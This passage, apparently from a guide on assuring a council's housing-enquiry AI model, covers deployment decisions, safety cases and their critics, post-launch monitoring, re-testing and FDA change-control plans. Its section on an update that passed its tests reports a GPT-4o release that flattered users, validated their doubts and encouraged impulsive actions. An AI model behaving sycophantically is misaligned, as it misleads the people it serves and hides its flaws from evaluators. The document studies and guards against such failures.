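| Deploy with conditions | The claims hold only as long as somebody keeps doing something | The council honours any wrong date its assistant gives |
| Limit the scope | A claim fails in one part of the context, and the organisation can reliably cut that part off | Office hours only |
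| Do not deploy | A claim fails throughout, or in a part that nobody can separate | The assistant misses emergencies, which can come up in any conversation |

On this evidence, the council should limit the assistant to office hours and attach the condition about dates. Residents who work during the day will lose the most from this limit, and some will miss a deadline that the assistant could have explained to them at night. The council should set a start date for the weekend rota so that the restriction doesn't become permanent through neglect.

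Someone other than the people who built the assistant should make this decision. In the Cross-Government Testing Community's framework, senior responsible owners and governance boards decide whether to go ahead. At the council, the internal auditor could recommend a decision, the head of the housing service could make it, and the audit committee could check that it follows from the assurance case. If the head of service overrules the auditor, both should write down their reasons.

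Whoever makes the decision also accepts the remaining risk, so they need to know how large it is. If questions are spread evenly over the week, about 4,800 conversations a month fall in office hours. The test result suggests that about six of these a month would include a harmful answer, and possibly as many as 20. The head of service should sign a statement that gives those numbers, the reasons for not reducing them further, and the date the acceptance expires. Residents bear the risk, so a tenants' panel should see the statement before the head of service signs it.

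A single combined score would not help with any of this. Suppose the council rates its six claims at 98, 100, 97, 73, 96 and 94 out of 100. The average is 93, which would clear a pass mark of 90. An assistant that scored 93 on everything, including emergencies, would have the same average, but it should not run at any hour. The head of service needs to know which claim failed, where and by how much, because the decision to open only in office hours depends on those details.

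### A one-page report

The decision-maker may never open the full case, so the first page has to be enough to decide on:

1. **Decision requested.** Open the assistant to all residents, weekdays from 9 to 5.
2. **What the council tested.** Version, dates, operating limits, and any difference from the version that will go live.
3. **Results.** One line per claim: the limit, the number of tests, the failures, the upper bound, and whether the evidence supports the claim.
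4. **What failed.** Officers answered 29 of 40 out-of-hours requests in time, against a requirement of 38.
5. **What nobody tested.** Night-time conversations with real residents; groups with too few cases.
6. **Main assumptions.** Two officers on duty; no change of model.
7. **Remaining risk.** About six harmful answers a month, possibly 20; who would suffer, and what the council will do for them.
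8. **Disagreements.** Any objection from the testers, the charity's adviser or the neighbouring council, in their own words.
9. **Recommendation and conditions.** Who must do what, and by when.
10. **Signatures and expiry date.**

Project teams are most likely to leave out the disagreements and what was not tested. A report without them should go back to its writers, because a test programme of this size always leaves something untested.

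### Safety cases at AI developers

The companies that build the most advanced models have begun to use safety cases too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them partly because writing out the argument helps developers and outsiders spot gaps in a risk assessment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration because unexpected behaviour at each new level of capability makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

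OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. The review covers the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may halt training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

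OpenAI also separates advice from decision. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an internal advisory group that reads one report on a model's dangerous capabilities and another on its safeguards, then assesses the remaining risk. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. The council's arrangement is similar, except that people from outside the council have already re-marked its tests.

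Feakins and colleagues think much of the work on frontier safety cases starts too late. It focuses on whether a finished model is safe to release, whereas safety engineers expect a case to begin at the design stage and continue until the system is retired.

### Criticisms and replies

A flawed safety case can do harm if people trust it. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft, XV230, in Afghanistan. Its safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers, and Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Haddon-Cave concluded that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss. He blamed an assumption that the aircraft was safe, when people should have been working to manage its risks.

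Hawkins connects the review with criticisms by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. A team that sets out to show that a system is safe tends to find evidence that it is. This bias gets worse if the team writes the case after development, when changing the design is expensive and the organisation has announced a launch date. The case then becomes paperwork that nobody uses. The council would face this problem if it had promised night-time service in a press release before the call-back drill.

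Researchers at York respond by building the search for counter-evidence into the method. Hawkins proposes six stages: develop one level of the risk argument, identify challenges to it, choose ways to address them, carry these out, obtain an independent review, and keep the case up to date. The writer has to look for challenges to each level of claims before adding the next. A simple challenge to the council's claim about reaching a person, such as "What happens on a Saturday?", would have exposed the problem months before the drill.

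Some researchers on frontier AI would go further and have reviewers read a "risk case", which sets out the dangers, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. That history is a reason for caution, but a written case against the system could still help a council.

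Numbers can also make a case look more certain than it is. Suppose the team feels 95% sure of each of six claims and multiplies these figures to get 74% for the top claim. That is correct only if the doubts are independent. If they all have the same cause, such as a test set unlike real enquiries, the result is 95%. If no two of the claims can be false together, it is 70%. The initial 95% is also only the team's feeling. The council should keep calculated bounds, such as 0.41%, next to the tests they come from, and describe its other doubts in words.

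The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt raises a more basic objection. He argues that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. That is good practice, but the Nimrod case shows that having a document doesn't guarantee it.

Nobody has good evidence on how much any of these remedies helps. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, report the criticism that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking, and accept that industries adopt them because they seem sensible. Hawkins demonstrates the six-stage method on a simplified pump and doesn't compare it with another method. Haddon-Cave's conclusion about XV230 is an expert judgement on one accident. The argument for writing an assurance case is therefore the more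 modest one that it costs little compared with the testing and forces somebody to notice that a claim about "any hour" has evidence only from weekdays.

The council can at least find out whether its reviewers read critically. Before they see the real case, the council could give them a copy with five planted faults, such as a result from an older version of the assistant or an assumption that the pilot disproved. If they find only one or two, the council should give them more time or choose other reviewers before it relies on their approval.

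## Monitoring and re-testing after launch

The council decided to open the assistant during office hours after testing one version, with one set of policy pages and the enquiries from one period. All of these will change. A rent rise brings in residents who have never claimed support, the housing team rewrites a deadline, the supplier replaces the model, and officers who used to check the assistant's drafts begin to trust them. The original results then describe an earlier service than the one residents are using.

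*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three NIST workshops and 87 papers. It found wide agreement that organisations should monitor AI systems after launch, but few established methods for doing so. Workshop participants were often unsure what to measure, or what to do after finding an anomaly. A monitoring plan should therefore state in advance how to interpret each signal and who responds to it.

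### Telling the kinds of change apart

People often call all of these changes "drift", but each needs a different response.

| What has changed | Example | What shows it | What can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | After a rent rise, many more residents ask about hardship payments | Topics, message lengths and languages in the logs | Fixed test questions |
| The correct answer | The deadline for challenging a decision falls from 21 days to 14 | The housing team's list of policy changes; officers who grade replies against today's policy | Logs, and tests with old expected answers |
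| The system | The supplier replaces the model or rebuilds the search index | Different replies to the same questions, with the same pages and clock | Counts of topics |
| The staff | Officers approve drafts without reading them | Deliberately planted errors that officers no longer catch | The override rate, which also falls when drafts improve |

A change in the correct answer is the easiest change to miss because the assistant can keep passing its tests. If the deadline falls from 21 days to 14 and nobody revises case HS-147, an assistant that still tells residents 21 days will pass, and one that gives the new deadline will fail. The council should list the test cases that depend on each policy page, so that whoever edits the page knows which cases to revise.

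To detect a change in the system, the council can run 200 fixed questions every night on a staging copy with frozen policy pages. The copy has to use the same model service as the live assistant, or the tests won't detect the supplier's updates. Some verdicts will change even when the system hasn't, because replies vary from run to run. If three of the 200 verdicts normally change overnight and one night 15 do, the council should call the supplier.

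These checks also help explain a rise in live errors. If the nightly results are steady but the mix of topics has changed, residents are probably asking harder questions. If the mix of topics is steady too, an out-of-date page or expected answer is a likely cause.

Growing reliance on the assistant can weaken monitoring. Officers who have learned a rule from the assistant may mark its mistakes as correct, so they should grade its answers with the policy page open. Residents also adapt to the assistant. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how to document how people change their behaviour after using a system, and Rao and colleagues list this among the gaps in current practice.

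### The council's monitoring plan

Monitoring needs a record of what is normal. *Beyond the Questionnaire* (2026), a concept paper on assurance in the UK public sector, proposes treating the start of live service as a separate phase. During this phase, the team records the inputs and results of the first weeks, sets alert thresholds, and formally hands the system over to the people who will run it. The proposal is based on a comparison of four governance frameworks and about six discussions with officials, and nobody has yet tested whether it improves results. It is still sensible, because a council that starts measuring six months after launch has no earlier data to show whether its current results are unusual.

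For each conversation, the council should log the messages, the time, the topic, the pages retrieved, the versions of the model, instructions and filters, and any hand-over to an officer, including when the officer replied. Rao and colleagues report that logs scattered across a system are a common obstacle. Using the same conversation number in the assistant, the search software and the officers' queue avoids most of this problem.

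Each month, two officers from outside the project grade 500 randomly chosen conversations. They also grade a separate sample on less common topics such as shared tenancies, which might come up in only two of the 500. Twenty replies from earlier months are mixed in without labels to check whether the officers have become stricter or more lenient.

The thresholds below are invented, but every plan needs something like them:

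| Signal | Trigger | Action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the random sample | 20 or more out of 500 | Find the cause within two working days; block a topic that accounts for most of them | Senior housing officer |
| Harmful answer | One | Contact the resident if possible; search the logs for others who received the same answer | Senior housing officer |
| Harmful answers in the random sample | Three in a month | Block the affected topics until they pass a re-test | Head of the housing service |
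| Missed emergency | One | Switch the assistant off immediately | Officer on duty |
| Nightly questions | 15 or more changed verdicts | Ask the supplier what changed; go back a version if an important answer is now wrong | Internal auditor |
| Mix of topics | A shift of 10 percentage points from the baseline | Grade 100 more conversations on the growing topics | Internal auditor |
| Planted errors | Officers catch fewer than 60% | Reduce the number of drafts each officer checks, and repeat the test | Head of the housing service |

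### How many conversations to grade

In testing, about 2.3% of the assistant's replies were wrong, most of them harmlessly. If that rate holds, a monthly sample of 500 graded conversations should contain 11 or 12 errors. An alarm set at 20 errors would go off falsely in about 1.3% of months, or roughly once in six years. If the error rate rose to 5%, the alarm would go off in about 87% of months.

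| Graded each month | Errors expected at 2.3% | Alarm at | False alarms | Months in which it catches a rise to 5% | Officers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 7 | 0.8% | 23% | 5 hours |
| 200 | 4.6 | 10 | 1.8% | 55% | 10 hours |
| 500 | 11.5 | 20 | 1.3% | 87% | 25 hours |

If the rate of wrong answers rose from 2.3% to 5%, a council checking 100 conversations a month would wait more than four months on average for the alarm. That rise means about 130 extra wrong answers a month among 4,800 office-hours conversations, so more than 500 residents could receive one before anybody noticed. A lower alarm threshold would detect the rise sooner, but it would cause so many false alarms that officers would learn to ignore them.

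Even 500 conversations are too few to catch a small increase in the error rate quickly. If the rate rose to 3.5%, the alarm would go off in only about 30% of months.

Harmful answers are even harder to track because they are so rare. At the rate found in testing, two in 1,549, a monthly sample would usually contain none or one, and the trigger of three would go off falsely in about 3% of months. If the true rate rose to the council's limit of 0.5%, the trigger would go off in only 46% of months. The council can add a slower alarm that pools three months and goes off at six harmful answers in 1,500 conversations. This alarm would go off falsely in about 1.4% of quarters and would catch a rate of 0.5% about 75% of the time. The council still needs the monthly trigger because it catches sudden failures sooner.

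### Which changes call for which re-test

| Change | Minimum re-test | Why a smaller test is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The whole final test on fresh questions, all emergency cases, and a new calibration of the grader | Anything the assistant does may have changed |
| Changed instructions | The full fault-finding set and all emergency cases; the final test too if the change affects most replies | A line about one topic can alter replies on others |
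| New data source | Search tests, questions on which the old and new sources conflict, and disclosure tests if the source holds personal data | The new source can displace a correct page that the assistant used to find |
| New user group | Real enquiries from that group, with its own error limit; 149 without a failure for a limit of 2% | Results from existing users may not apply |
| Incident | The failed conversation, variations on it, and the full fault-finding set | A fix can break something else |

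The Cross-Government Testing Community also suggests scheduled re-tests, such as quarterly regression tests or a yearly audit. These matter most when nobody thinks anything has changed, because a supplier may alter a filter and not consider the change worth announcing.

Changes to an assistant's instructions look trivial and are easy to under-test. Suppose residents complain that replies are too long, and a developer adds "answer in no more than three sentences". The tone improves and every amount is still right, but the assistant no longer mentions that residents must apply within a month.

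Comparing only the total number of errors can miss this kind of damage. If the old and new versions each get 12 of 500 questions wrong, the new version may still have corrected nine old errors and introduced nine others, including a wrong deadline. The council should list every question whose verdict changed and have an officer read those replies first.

### An update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Within days, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the problem, and on 28 April it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

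*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI came to release a sycophantic model update. Offline evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test that measured sycophancy, and it released the update because the other results were good. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

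The company gave this explanation after the fact, and outsiders can't check how much each change contributed. Two of the company's points apply to the council. Residents might well rate an assistant higher if it told them they "should be fine", which is another reason not to let ratings outweigh an officer's check of the facts. When an experienced tester feels uneasy about a version that has passed, the release should wait until someone has written and run a test for the concern.

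### From an incident to a test case

Suppose a resident who rents a room from a relative asks about support, and the assistant wrongly replies that relatives can never be landlords. The resident complains a week later. The council can turn the complaint into a permanent test as follows:

1. Save the conversation with the exact versions and pages, before routine deletion removes them.
2. Run the question 20 times to see how often the error appears. Suppose that it appears in four runs.
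3. Find the cause, by giving the model the right page by hand and checking whether the page itself is clear.
4. Remove personal details and write the case, with about ten variations, such as a parent, a cousin or a different spelling.
5. Give half the variations to the developers and keep the rest for checking the repair.
6. After the repair, run the original question again. An error that used to appear in a fifth of runs would stay hidden through 14 runs less than 5% of the time.
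7. Search the logs for other residents who received the same answer, and correct it.

The new cases belong in the fault-finding set, not in the random sample of enquiries.

Some incidents should also change the risk ranking or the contract. *Beyond the Questionnaire* gives the example of a department's letter-sorting system that, after a policy change, starts to misroute a type of letter that used to be rare. The department would record the cause, revise its list of risks and its purchasing requirements, and tell comparable departments, because any with the same supplier probably have the same fault.

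### Going back to an earlier version, and withdrawing the system

Restoring an earlier version means restoring the model, instructions, filters and search settings that worked together, because the old model under new instructions is a combination that nobody has tested. The council must keep today's policy pages, though, or the assistant will give residents last year's rules.

The person on duty should follow a written procedure: block the affected topic or show the fixed page, restore the old settings, run the emergency cases and 50 ordinary questions, reopen, and record the time of each step. The council should rehearse this before launch and once a quarter. The contract requires the supplier to keep the old version available, but a rehearsal may show that restarting it takes two days. An old version can also have a security flaw that the update repaired, in which case the fixed page is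 better.

Going back doesn't help if the old version has the same fault or the supplier has retired it. The council should withdraw the assistant altogether if:

- it has missed an emergency and nobody can find out why;
- harmful answers exceed the limit in two quarters running, despite repairs;
- the supplier retires the current model and the replacement fails the final test;
- the council can no longer spare officers to grade conversations.

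The last condition will seem harsh to a manager whose assistant is performing well, but the council has no current evidence of good performance without grading.

Withdrawing a system needs its own plan. The Cross-Government Testing Community expects teams to archive or delete personal data under their retention policy, record what they learned, and make sure no forgotten model keeps running. The council also has to remove the assistant's address from its letters and find staff to handle up to 4,800 enquiries a month.

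### Planned changes to medical devices

Manufacturers of medical devices face stricter rules, because a significant change to an authorised device generally requires a new submission to the regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets them obtain approval for some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its final guidance for devices that use AI, recommends three parts. Regulators from several countries describe nearly the same three in IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). The council could borrow the format for its supplier's minor model updates:

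| Part | What it contains | The council's version |
|---|---|---|
| Description of changes | Each planned change, the reason for it and its boundaries | Minor updates to the same model; no new tools, data or user groups |
| Change plan | Test data, methods, acceptance criteria fixed in advance, release steps and notices to users | At most three harmful replies to 1,549 fresh enquiries; no missed emergencies; release to 5% of visitors first |
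| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together | Whether a model that writes shorter replies, under instructions to be brief, omits conditions |

Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. The plan can cover only changes within the device's original intended use. It should also include a way to prevent changes that fail their criteria from reaching users. In the December 2024 version of its guidance, FDA warned that departing from an authorised plan would generally put the device in breach of federal law, and that FDA could respond with measures such as seizure. Deciding not to make a planned change does not count as departing from the plan.

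IMDRF also recommends monitoring the cumulative effect of changes. If a test allows accuracy to fall by half a percentage point, ten updates could each pass and together lower it by five points. The council should therefore compare every new version with both the previous version and the one it originally launched.

*FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, from the Congressional Research Service, explains that predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) have a basis in statute, although the 2025 guidance on them is nonbinding. Of 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The study's researchers found all four elements they looked for in 72% of the plans. They consider the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and don't know what causes it. The study doesn't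 show whether devices with a plan are safer.

A plan works best for changes the manufacturer chooses, but a device built on a supplier's language model can change when the supplier updates the model. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that FDA has asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, and that it maintains they must evaluate the finished device, not just the model inside it. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that performance may also drift without any distinct change. Possible remedies FDA has raised include periodic benchmarking and clinician review of sample outputs, which resemble the council's nightly questions and monthly grading.

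These ideas come from FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper that is neither draft nor final guidance, so they are not yet policy. The comment period closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments. FDA's priorities for 2026 also include finalising guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

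### Errors that leave no trace

Grading can catch a wrong answer, but a resident who wrongly gives up leaves a log that looks like a satisfied user's. With about six harmful conversations a month and a complaint about one in 20 of them, the council would receive roughly one complaint every three months, so a quarter without complaints is almost no evidence of safety.

Surveys don't solve this. A participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, and Rao and colleagues cite research showing that people may not report a problem if reporting is burdensome or they don't know they can. The council can get better evidence by continuing the pilot's follow-up calls, with 50 residents a month who agreed to them, and by comparing the number of late applications with the number in the same months before launch. Late applications have many causes and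 take months to appear, so they can support a suspicion that something is wrong but can't provide early warning.

Better records would make harm easier to trace, but they also put residents' privacy at risk. The conversations mention debts, illness and violence at home, and Rao and colleagues warn that even timestamps and details of activity can help identify a user. A resident who fears that a partner or landlord could see the record may leave out the most important fact.

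A reasonable compromise is to delete the full text after 90 days, except for graded conversations with personal details removed, and to keep only the date, topic, versions and page numbers for a year. Residents could choose to leave a telephone number for corrections. If the council discovers in month five that the system gave out a wrong deadline in month one, it will know roughly how many people received it but can't contact most of them. It should then publish the correction and accept late applications from anyone whose dates fit.
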